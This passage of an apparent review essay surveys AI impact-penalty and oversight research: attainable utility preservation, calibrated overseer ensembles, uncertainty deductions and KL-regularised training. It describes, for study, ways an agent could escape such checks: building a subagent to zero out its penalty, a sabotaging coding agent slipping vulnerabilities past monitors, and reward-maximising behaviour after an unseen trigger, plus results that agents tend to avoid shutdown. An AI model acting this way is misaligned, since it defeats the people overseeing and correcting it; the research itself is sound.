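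In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (NeurIPS 2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved their experiments to SafeLife, the game of living cells in which Wainwright and Eckersley had tried a starting-state penalty. SafeLife boards have billions of possible states, so an agent can't learn a value for each one separately. The researchers therefore needed an auxiliary goal that a neural network could learn to pursue.

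They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder to compress each view of the board into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing what it would represent. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain from each situation. Finally, they trained the agent on the task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

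The comparison agents included two trained by standard methods without a penalty (PPO and DQN), one penalised for differences from the starting state, and an AUP agent with a cruder auxiliary reward. Side effects meant disturbance to green patterns, measured against how those patterns would have developed by themselves. The table gives AUP's results relative to PPO:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
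|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The agent with the starting-state penalty did less damage than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but consistently earned less reward. On boards with spawners, it usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. AUP did best there relative to the alternatives, which is encouraging for an agent in a changing world. But the side-effect score covered only the green patterns. It left out damage to the spawners' yellow growth, which Wainwright and Eckersley had also measured, so the results don't show whether AUP agents leave new things alone.

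The researchers tested these agents on the same boards they had trained on. In separate runs on the first task, some agents got a new board in every episode. The best AUP setting in those runs earned about as much reward as PPO (32.0 against 32.1) and cut the side-effect score by 22%, from 5.04 to 3.95. With eight training boards, the default setting had cut it by almost half, so most of the benefit disappeared on unfamiliar boards.

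### Whose abilities does it preserve?

AUP measures what the agent can do, so it can miss the loss of abilities that people care about having themselves. Imagine a delivery robot that opens a gate by radio and breaks the handle that people use. The robot can still make all its deliveries, but the people are locked out. AUP would register the damage if an auxiliary goal rewarded intact handles, but not if all the goals were about parcels.

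Turner replies that he would ideally measure people's ability to achieve their goals, but that this is complicated, and that the agent's own abilities are a workable substitute that also produces better behaviour. The repeated game gives him another argument, because if people can correct the agent, they can use it to achieve whatever it is still able to achieve. This reply is good for a factory robot that takes new instructions every morning, but weaker for people who never instruct the agent, such as the neighbours on the other side of the gate.

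### A second machine that escapes the penalty

Stuart Armstrong objects that an agent could avoid the penalty by building a subagent, a second agent that does the work while the first one's abilities stay the same. Suppose two auxiliary values are 10 if the agent does nothing. Building a powerful machine that obeys the agent might raise both to 50, for a penalty of 40λ. The agent could instead build a machine that ignores its orders, pursues the learned reward at full strength, and helps or hinders the agent just enough to keep both values at 10. The penalty would then be zero and would not restrain the machine.

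When Turner first proposed AUP, he had argued that creating a powerful successor has about as much impact as being one, because the penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame. This argument covers a machine that the agent can command or that gets in its way, but not one designed to leave the agent's attainable utilities unchanged. Intent verification would stop an agent from restricting itself to bring those utilities back down, since that doesn't advance its task. But in Armstrong's case, the new machine restricts the agent. The agent only builds the machine, which does advance the task.

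More auxiliary goals would make the trick harder, because the machine has to hold the attainable value of every goal steady at once. Thirty unrelated goals constrain it far more than two, and the SafeLife agents had only one auxiliary goal.

### Choosing the no-op, the goals and the weight

AUP has the same problems as other methods that compare an action with doing nothing, such as the car that crashes when its driver stops steering. It has another problem when it looks several steps ahead. The agent evaluates each action as if it would stay idle afterwards, so it avoids any plan that would do harm if it stopped halfway. A surgical robot would have to judge its first incision by what would happen to the patient if it made the cut and then stopped. The advantage is that people can switch the agent off in the middle of a job without causing a disaster.

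The choice of auxiliary goals mattered a great deal in SafeLife. Turner had conjectured that for advanced agents the particular goals hardly matter, because power helps with nearly all of them. One meaningless goal did work well, in line with this. But adding more goals of the same kind made things worse:

| Auxiliary goals | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
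| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With four goals, the agent completed less of its task and did more damage than with one. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on the grid-world results, and couldn't explain why it happened. For practical use, the 2019 paper suggests goals related to the job. A robot that has already learned to handle vases, clean floors and operate machinery would then avoid disturbing any of these.

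The penalty weight needs just as much care. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 in SafeLife cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but also cut the task reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At 5, the agent stopped moving. Turner proposes starting with a very strict limit on impact and relaxing it in small steps until the agent becomes useful. The post *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* describes the grid-world results as experimental support for this approach, though a mistake in those worlds only lowered a hidden score by two points. Turner concedes that nobody knows which plans the next step will allow until they try it, and that people may be too greedy to stop in time.

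### Turner's later judgement

Turner first presented AUP as a solution to the problem of low impact that also took major steps against an AI's drives to protect itself and acquire resources. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he makes the more limited claim that AUP produces conservative behaviour that preserves options in grid worlds and SafeLife. He starts by admitting that people don't know how to align a very intelligent AI with human interests, and asks whether they can still build agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own. He also proves that most reward functions lead an optimal agent to avoid being switched off, so the problem AUP was meant to solve looks more general than before.

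He has since rejected a premise of his original proposal, that a reward function specifies the agent's goals. He thinks rewards during training often work more like a learning rate for each piece of data, shaping the circuits that a network ends up with. If he is right, subtracting a penalty from the reward during training doesn't guarantee that the trained system will have low impact as a goal. This criticism applies less to a planner that calculates the penalty before each action, as the best grid-world agents did.

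### Letting observed harm set the weight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also apply the penalty at the moment of choice. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), keeps the form of AUP but replaces the values Qᵢ with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks. A main agent proposes some actions and rates each with a utility U. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

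U(s, a) − λₜ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, summed over the overseers

Here qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. Nobody has to find the right weight in advance, because the system adjusts it after every step:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ measures how much harm the last action did, from 0 to 1. The target α is the average loss that people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to the weight. With η at 0.3 and α at 5%, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one fully harmful one, so the rate of harmful actions settles at one in twenty.

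Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the bound is 8.7% after 300 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless, that the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, and that the system learns the true loss after each step. Random errors or short delays in the reported loss weaken the bound only a little.

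Bad overseers make the guarantee slow to take effect. If a harmful action beats the default by 0.5 in utility but the overseers' scores differ by only 0.01 in total, the weight has to reach 50 before the default wins. With η at 0.3, the bound then allows about 168 harmful steps on top of the target.

In the main experiment, a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of coming from an agent with secret instructions to insert a vulnerability. Ten overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each patch and four random files from the project. The default, which was the patch written with the least effort, was never sabotaged and solved 12% of the issues. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29% but let through a vulnerability 55% of the time.

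I calculated the last column below from these figures. It shows what a lottery between those two policies would solve, without overseers, if it let through vulnerabilities at the same rate as CCO.

| Target | Vulnerabilities let through | Issues solved | Solved by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

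CCO met its targets but solved only about one to four more issues out of 300 than the lottery would. Meeting a target is therefore weak evidence that the overseers can recognise sabotage, because the controller can also meet it by letting some through and then falling back on the default.

The results look better in text-based adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed violations on 21.5% of steps and earned a reward of 54.0. With a 15% target, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, but the difference in reward is well within the variation between runs. In a second game, a 10% target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. A language model judged what counted as a violation in these runs, so the rates depend on its judgement.

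The adjustable weight is most useful when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared CCO with fixed-weight AUP in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step winter run, the AUP agent once waited 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the CCO agent visited 36. The CCO agent did more harm than the AUP agent that winter (55 vs. 19) but less in summer (61 vs. 88). Over longer runs, the two agents did harm at almost equal rates, and CCO earned a reward of 70 to AUP's 62.

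CCO keeps AUP's absolute value, which is harder to justify here than in AUP. A large gain in ability may mean that an AUP agent is gathering power, whereas a high score in the coding experiment meant that an overseer thought the patch looked clean and safe. If all ten overseers score the default patch at 0.5 and a better one at 0.9, the better patch gets a penalty of 4λ, the same as a suspicious patch that they all score at 0.1.

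The overseers also had instructions to flag anything unusual or inconsistent with the project's style, so their scores reintroduce a form of novelty avoidance. This avoidance applies to the agent's own patches and gives the agent no reason to stop others from writing unusual code.

Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average. One disaster in ten thousand steps is far below a 5% target. The weight also responds only to recorded harm. If an agent obstructs other people's projects and nobody records that as a loss, each obstruction is treated as a harmless step and lowers the weight.

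## The case for caution that shrinks as the agent learns

The weight in Overman and Bayati's system falls after every harmless step, even if the agent has learned nothing about the action it is considering. Other researchers would tie caution to what the agent knows about that action. A surgical AI should avoid a new operation while it can't tell whether the operation helps patients, and should stop avoiding it once trials show that it does. A fixed novelty penalty would still apply in full after the trials, because the operation would be just as unlike the old data.

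### Why the best-looking option disappoints

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if their estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one means picking the one with the most favourable error.

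The effect is weaker when one option really is better. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, people pick the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally printed. With the values three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

Chosen plans tend to be overrated by more when they are novel, because people know less about them. Suppose a familiar plan and a new one are both worth zero, but the estimates of their value have standard errors of 1 and 3. An agent that picks the higher estimate will choose each plan half the time. It will have overrated the familiar plan by 0.25 on average when it chooses that one, and the new plan by 2.27 when it chooses the new one.

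Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayesian methods before comparing them. In the simplest case, with bell-shaped errors, the adjustment is

adjusted value = m + (x − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is a plan's estimated value and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Plans of this kind have an average value of m, and τ is the standard deviation of their values. If m and τ are both 2, a familiar plan with x = 6 and σ = 1 has an adjusted value of 5.2. A new plan with x = 8 and σ = 3 has an adjusted value of 3.8, so the agent picks the familiar one. If trials reduce the new plan's σ to 1 and x stays at 8, its adjusted value rises to 6.8 and the agent switches to it.

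### A deduction that trials can reduce

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, would apply similar reasoning to an agent that is unsure what people want. The agent keeps many hypotheses about the intended reward, works out what a plan is worth under them, and calculates

score = mean − k · σ

where σ is now the standard deviation of its uncertainty about the plan's reward. His rule of thumb is to set k at 5. A plan with a mean of 8 and a σ of 3 then scores −7, and the agent leaves it alone. If trials cut σ to 1 and the mean stays at 8, the score is 3 and the agent goes ahead.

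The number of trials this takes depends on how noisy they are. If each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 3, the figures are:

| Trials | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

A fixed penalty of 15 would leave the score at −7 throughout. Trials can also count against the plan. If eight of them bring the mean down to 4, the plan scores −1 and the agent still refuses it.

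An unfamiliarity penalty with an updated reference distribution also shrinks over time, but only as outcomes become more common. If people take up a harmful habit, the penalty on it falls as fast as it would for a cure that spread at the same rate. Under Dearnaley's rule, evidence about the habit reduces σ but also lowers the mean.

The deduction is meant for Knightian uncertainty, where the agent doesn't know which model to trust. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, Dearnaley separates this from known odds. A new drug with an estimated success rate of 80% would incur a deduction, but an established drug that has worked for 80% of many thousands of patients would incur almost none.

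The right value of k depends on how many plans the agent compares, because each plan is another chance for an error that makes a plan look better than it is. Among 40 equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors, about one will look at least two standard deviations too good. It takes about 3.5 million plans for one to look at least five standard deviations too good. Dearnaley thinks the distinction between known odds and Knightian uncertainty stops mattering when an agent only has to accept or reject a single bet, but a search has often already selected that bet from many plans.

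The agent also needs a reason to run the trials. Dearnaley proposes that it estimate the harm an experiment could do under every plausible hypothesis, giving extra weight to those that make the experiment look dangerous, and run the experiment if the value of the knowledge is likely to outweigh that harm. Most reinforcement learning systems have no place for this motive because they use a single number for how good a plan is, and his scheme needs a second for how urgently to investigate it. Cohen and Hutter's agent does not need experiments because it learns from its mentor.

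If the deduction applies to states of the world, the agent can still have a reason to interfere while it is unsure. With a 0.4 chance that people will adopt the novelty anyway, doing nothing scores 0.4 × (−7) = −2.8, and preventing it scores 0. After eight good trials, doing nothing scores +1.2, so the agent no longer has that reason. An agent that looks ahead to its better-informed score therefore has reason to delay people until the trials are over, but not to stop them permanently. If it instead judges the future by its present doubts, it will see no value in the trials and prefer a permanent ban. Some doubts about uploading may also remain after any number of trials.

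Dearnaley would have an agent expect its mistakes to pull the world towards the result of acting at random, instead of always planning for the worst outcome it can imagine. His reason is that a mistaken plan behaves rather like a random one. On a test with five choices per question, guessing gives a score of about 20%. Mistakes pull a good student down towards that score, but they would raise the score of somebody who was choosing wrong answers on purpose. Likewise, throwing grenades at random would damage a city but might improve a minefield. People have put a lot of work into most of the places they live, so a mistake there will usually make things worse.

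Dearnaley also argues that an AI which couldn't handle this uncertainty would be a poor scientist, and so less dangerous. An AI that could handle it would study human preferences before acting on a large scale, and asking people what they want might become the main limit on how fast it changed the world. This argument covers only AI systems built to learn what people value. An excellent scientist with a fixed goal could be careful about its experiments without caring whether people liked the results, and Dearnaley expects hardwired goals to lead to disaster. He knows of no way to do all the necessary calculations with current deep learning alone.

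### If every hypothesis is wrong

Dearnaley considers this version of Goodhart's law a problem that statisticians solved decades ago. In *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, disputes a similar claim by Armstrong. Bayesian adjustment removes the expected disappointment if the agent's starting probabilities are correct. A weaker requirement, the realizability assumption, is that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski considers even this unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any set of hypotheses it can hold.

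Suppose an agent tests a new painkiller, and under all its hypotheses, a drug's value depends only on how patients feel in the first month. Eight good trials bring σ down to 1 and the score up to 3. If the drug destroys the liver after ten years, its true value may be −50. None of the hypotheses covers the tenth year, so σ doesn't reflect this danger, and the trials make the agent less cautious about a drug that is as harmful as before.

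Demski puts more trust in calibration, which means that nobody could improve the agent's estimates by a systematic correction, such as lowering all the high ones. An agent that has seen many high estimates turn out to be too high can learn to correct them even if none of its hypotheses is true. But it can't learn this from extreme cases it has rarely met, and novel outcomes are often extreme cases.

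Including the true reward function in the set may not be enough either. Suppose it has a weight of 40%, a false one has 60%, and both give scores from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 1 on the false function and 0 on the true one averages 0.6, while the opposite plan averages 0.4, so an agent that maximises the average picks the plan with no real value. Demski concludes that, in the worst case, the true function needs a weight above one half to guarantee it any influence. Subtracting five standard deviations from each average would help here. The standard deviation is 0.49 for both plans, so their scores fall to −1.85 and −2.05, and the agent does nothing if doing nothing scores 0.

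Demski accepts that an agent can safely optimise harder as it becomes more certain about the reward, but he doubts that anything short of perfect accuracy would justify unlimited optimisation.

### When a mixture of reward functions is enough

In the comments on Demski's post, Armstrong agrees that the true reward has to be in the set, and says he puts it there by definition. He would specify a process that turns evidence about people into a description of their preferences, and count whatever it produced as the true reward. The set of possible results would have to be enormous. Demski would still prefer a method that works without the assumption, partly because people don't have an exact utility function for the process to find.

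Armstrong responds that the one-half threshold applies only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. Suppose an agent has ten units to divide between two things that people may value, with weights of 60% and 40%. If value is proportional to the amount, the agent puts all ten units into the more likely candidate. If value rises with the square root of the amount, it splits them about 6.9 to 3.1, and the less likely candidate still reaches 55% of its maximum value. Armstrong thinks that, by human standards, value drops steeply when any key ingredient is missing. He would therefore combine the candidates with a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on the lowest score but gives some credit for the others.

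Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that an agent without such information may be right to maximise one candidate reward. For example, a robot might earn a reward for every turn it spends on a particular square, but not know whether that square is the one to its left or the one to its right. If it thinks the left square is slightly more likely, can reach both equally easily and can't find out more, its best plan is to go left and stay there. Armstrong thinks people who dislike this behaviour know something about the reward that the agent doesn't, such as that it has diminishing returns.

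People's expectation that a proxy will go wrong is itself useful information for an agent. *All I know is Goodhart* discusses an agent whose proxy is the number of pieces of metal it produces, when people may actually want the number of true nails. Twice the number of pieces minus the number of true nails is another possible goal that fits the proxy equally well. The average of these two goals is the number of pieces, so an agent that thinks them equally likely will make as much metal as it can. But people who worry about Goodhart's law already think nails are the more plausible goal, and an agent that knew this would have a reason to make true nails.

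### When a concept comes apart

The agent can't tell from Armstrong's conditions when its list of candidates is out of date. For that, he looks at concepts like "happiness", which covers features that usually occur together, such as smiling and saying that life is good. He uses the term "model splintering" for when such features separate and the concept no longer clearly applies. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new cases.

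In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI that earns rewards for pictures of happy people. In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The AI then gains the ability to change the text, so a picture can show an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Either the face or the text could explain the old rewards. The AI is supposed to notice this and list both possibilities.

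Something new can still fit a familiar concept. A car in a new colour is still a car, although a penalty based on rarity might apply because of the colour. Concept extrapolation is more selective than the formulas Armstrong calls "syntactic", because it requires caution only where the agent can no longer tell how to apply what people taught it.

He suggests measuring how far a reward has splintered with

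gap = Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r), summed over the candidate rewards r

The weight f(r) is higher for candidates that are simple and fit the labelled data, and m(r) is the most the agent could expect to earn if it pursued r alone. Suppose smiles and survey clicks are two equally weighted candidates for measuring customer happiness. While the agent can only give good service, its best plan earns 10 on both, and the gap is zero. Later it finds that it could fake 100 clicks or force 100 smiles, but that pursuing both would get it at most 60 of each. The gap is now 100 − 60 = 40, from which the agent can infer that the choice between the candidates matters.

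The gap can grow just because the agent has become more powerful. Armstrong imagines an AI police officer that is rewarded when people obey the law. The law is fixed during training, but a powerful AI could rewrite it so that everyone complied.

The measure can also miss a broken concept. A commenter gives the example of a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs that learns to tell them apart by colour. It calls a white cat a dog without any sign that something is wrong. If none of its candidates refers to shape, the gap is zero, which is Demski's objection again.

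Once the agent has a list of candidates, it can ask people about cases that separate them, preferably candidates that fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together. It can also act on a cautious mixture, such as the smooth minimum. Asking becomes less useful when the agent can predict the answers, because it can then choose its own reward by choosing its questions. Armstrong would have it learn from examples of questions labelled honest or manipulative. A powerful enough agent could eventually predict and influence those labels too, and would then have to use its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

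Armstrong says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He strongly believes, but hasn't proved, that an AI trained on videos of happy people could find the idea of real happy people fairly easily. Videos of happy people fit the training data best, but real happy people fit it far better than stock prices do. His favourite human example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote that sentence didn't intend this result, so designers might not recognise a successful extrapolation of their own values.

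### Whether an AI can judge the new cases

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who proposed the danger-sign thresholds, argued that concept extrapolation is harder than it looks to people. When people ask themselves whether some strange future counts as "human flourishing", they imagine it from different angles and notice how they feel about it. The term largely means "good" to them, so it seems to extend well to new cases. An AI that learned the term from examples has the associations but not the human reactions that people keep returning to.

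Byrnes gives the example of an AI that could help an unhappy religious fundamentalist by talking him out of his faith. Doing so would fit some of the AI's associations with the behaviour its designers wanted and clash with others. The AI might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about.

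He is writing about future AI systems that learn from rewards somewhat like brains do, and he doesn't think more learning would necessarily help. Such a system learns to exploit the flaws in its reward if it keeps adjusting its desires to fit that reward, but if its designers stop the adjustment early, it has to apply half-formed concepts to a changing world.

Commenters reply that language models already judge many new cases well. One points to Anthropic's Claude Opus, which can reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations using moral ideas from its training. This commenter thinks people also learn much of their morality from culture, since hardly anyone objected to slavery until the eighteenth century, even among those who saw it every day. Another commenter guesses that Byrnes's moral judgements after a day's reflection would be closer to those of Claude 4 Opus than to most people's.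 But this commenter is 70% confident that, after much longer reflection, most people would end up closer to Byrnes than the model would.

Byrnes thinks current language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people, but he expects later systems to depend less on imitation. He also denies that the strange futures in these tests are new to the models, which were trained on a great deal of science fiction. By that standard uploading is familiar too, since people have written about it for decades, though no one has done it. Neither side cites an experiment on cases that human writing doesn't cover.

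### Tests of asking for help

An AI that can't judge a new case can still ask for help if it can tell that it needs it. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research agenda based on this idea and reports the results so far.

One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right-hand wall. Its training rewards fit the goals of getting the coin and reaching the wall equally well, so it should have asked which was right.

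The researchers let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of the level and compared several signals for when to do so. Ensemble disagreement and a standard anomaly detector did no better than handing over at random at the start. The agent did better when it asked for help whenever its probability for its preferred action fell below a threshold. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also worked well, because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. Where reaching the wrong goal does harm, help could come too late with this method. These results come from only one game, but they give designers a reason to be wary of estimating σ from an ensemble.

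Plaut and his collaborators also tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer didn't match how often it was right, and more capable models were no better calibrated. However, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities, more reliably so in the more capable models. Designers could therefore use these probabilities to decide which questions to refer to a person, but they would get the wrong deduction if they treated them as the actual chance of being right.

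In another experiment, 12 language models could quit any of 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. A separate model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. When the instructions said exactly when to quit, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. When the instructions simply mentioned the option, safety rose by 0.17. The experiment didn't test instructions that asked the models to be careful without mentioning quitting, so the option itself may not explain the improvement.

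Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor. At each step it either follows its trained policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches it nothing. They assume the policy does well in the most familiar situation, and that its reward can't fall too quickly as situations become less familiar. If the reward starts at 1 and falls by at most 0.5 for each unit of distance, a situation two units away can't be worse than 0, but one ten units away could be as bad as −4. The agent tries its policy in the nearer situations until it has enough evidence that the policy does badly there, and abstains in those too far away. The longer it will operate, the further out it explores. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, falls towards zero.

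The proof assumes that the agent measures unfamiliarity exactly and that reward never drops suddenly, as it would with a dose that is safe up to some level and fatal just above it. It also assumes that each situation arises independently of earlier ones, so the agent's choices can't ruin its later prospects or prevent other people from changing the world. The theorem therefore doesn't address interference.

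## How much useful work survives the penalty

Whenever Liaw and Plaut's agent abstains, its users get nothing from it. Steven Byrnes discusses a similar restriction on powerful AI in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He accepts that an out-of-distribution penalty, if anyone can build one, might make an agent less able to exploit errors in a learned reward. But he argues that the AI would give up too much, because the penalty would also stop it from coming up with new ideas.

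Byrnes also argues that an AI that had escaped human control wouldn't have to stay close to anybody's data or wait for a person's approval. To compete with it, an AI defending people would need to think of unusual strategies and carry them out by itself. He therefore rules out any scheme that prevents out-of-distribution behaviour.

Developers already limit how far RLHF can change a chatbot. Byrnes thinks this limit takes away little of the chatbot's ability, because most of that ability doesn't come from RLHF, and that it prevents harmless failures such as repeating the word "bean". He thinks an AI that got its abilities from reinforcement learning could hardly do anything impressive under the same limit.

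### New results from familiar means

Defenders of caution can reply that a new result often needs no new kind of action. A chemist can discover a drug by running a standard test on ten thousand compounds, and a new proof may consist entirely of ordinary steps. A penalty on unfamiliar actions allows such work, but a penalty on unfamiliar outcomes might still penalise the agent for discovering the drug.

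For a KL penalty, we can calculate where familiar means run out. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, and the agent maximises its reward minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/λ), which gives these success rates:

| How often the reference policy succeeds | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
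| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With λ at 0.1, the agent becomes reliable at something the reference policy manages once in a hundred tries, but stays poor at something the reference policy manages once in a million. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating the penalty as a choice of which mixture of answers the agent should aim for. The reply to Byrnes therefore works for ideas the reference policy already produces now and then, but he is right about ideas it would never produce.

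The multiplication also applies to a bad answer that scores 1 by mistake, so a penalty weight low enough to let rare good ideas through will also let rare exploits through.

An agent could instead describe a new method and let people try it first. Dearnaley's deduction would then shrink as the results came in. But a language model acts by writing, so a KL penalty on its output can also discourage it from describing the method.

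A penalty also wastes effort if the learned reward was already safe to maximise. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often that happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at various distances from it. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, it never fell from its peak, so holding the agent back could not have helped. People don't choose reward functions at random, so the share could be very different in practice.

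### Penalties on actions and on the states an agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much improvement remains under a penalty in five settings. Two were the traffic and insulin simulators, and a third was a chatbot trained with RLHF. In the fourth, an agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and its reward leaves out some of the rules' political downsides. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.

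In each setting, the researchers trained agents on the faulty reward, with or without a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and then scored them by the intended reward. The table gives the median of five runs:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
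| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The last column shows roughly how much improvement on the reference policy was possible. With the penalty on actions, agents achieved 70% of that improvement in traffic but almost none in the pandemic and insulin simulators. With the penalty on states and actions, they achieved 84% in traffic, 11% in the pandemic and 86% with insulin. Even with the better penalty, the share of improvement lost varied widely between tasks.

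These results make the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights for each penalty and reported the one that did best by the intended reward, which designers outside a simulation can't measure. However, the penalty on states and actions also did well over a wider range of weights than the penalty on actions alone.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence treats extreme departures more harshly than KL does. If an agent gets into some situation a thousand times as often as the reference policy, each visit counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

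true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here the proxy is the faulty reward, and r is its correlation with the intended reward in the situations the reference policy visits. The formula measures each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation, the intended reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 instead, the intended reward may have fallen by up to 0.25 standard deviations.

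The theorem covers only agents that never do anything the reference policy would never do, so it gives no guarantee when an agent needs to take a new kind of step, which is the case Byrnes has in mind. The agents it covers can still improve on the reference policy by doing the right familiar things more often, as the defenders of caution claim. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee of this sort.

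### An agent can stay close to an imitator and still behave unlike people

The quality of the reference policy limits how well a penalty of this kind can work. For language models, that policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can stay close to the imitator while doing things those people would never do.

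Suppose a trusted person never presses a red button, but the imitator hasn't seen enough of her to be sure and presses it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of her behaviour from the imitator's is only 0.01, so the imitation is good by the usual measure. An agent that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Unprecedented events make this worse. A careful imitator must give some weight to the hypothesis that people behave normally until some event and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Nothing that happens before the event can count against this hypothesis, just as nothing could refute the twin in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. If the hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the plain one, the imitator gives it about a millionth as much weight. After the event, the agent can adopt the reward-maximising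 behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). That total covers the agent's whole lifetime, because only the switch adds to the divergence.

More training data hardly helps, because some simple events will never have happened in the data, however much of it an imitator has seen. The four researchers prove that the safe KL budget grows extremely slowly as the data increases. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

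They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned up to one point for each reply from a student, depending on how positive the reply sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy for the teacher. In each conversation, the agent could depart from what Mixtral would have written by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

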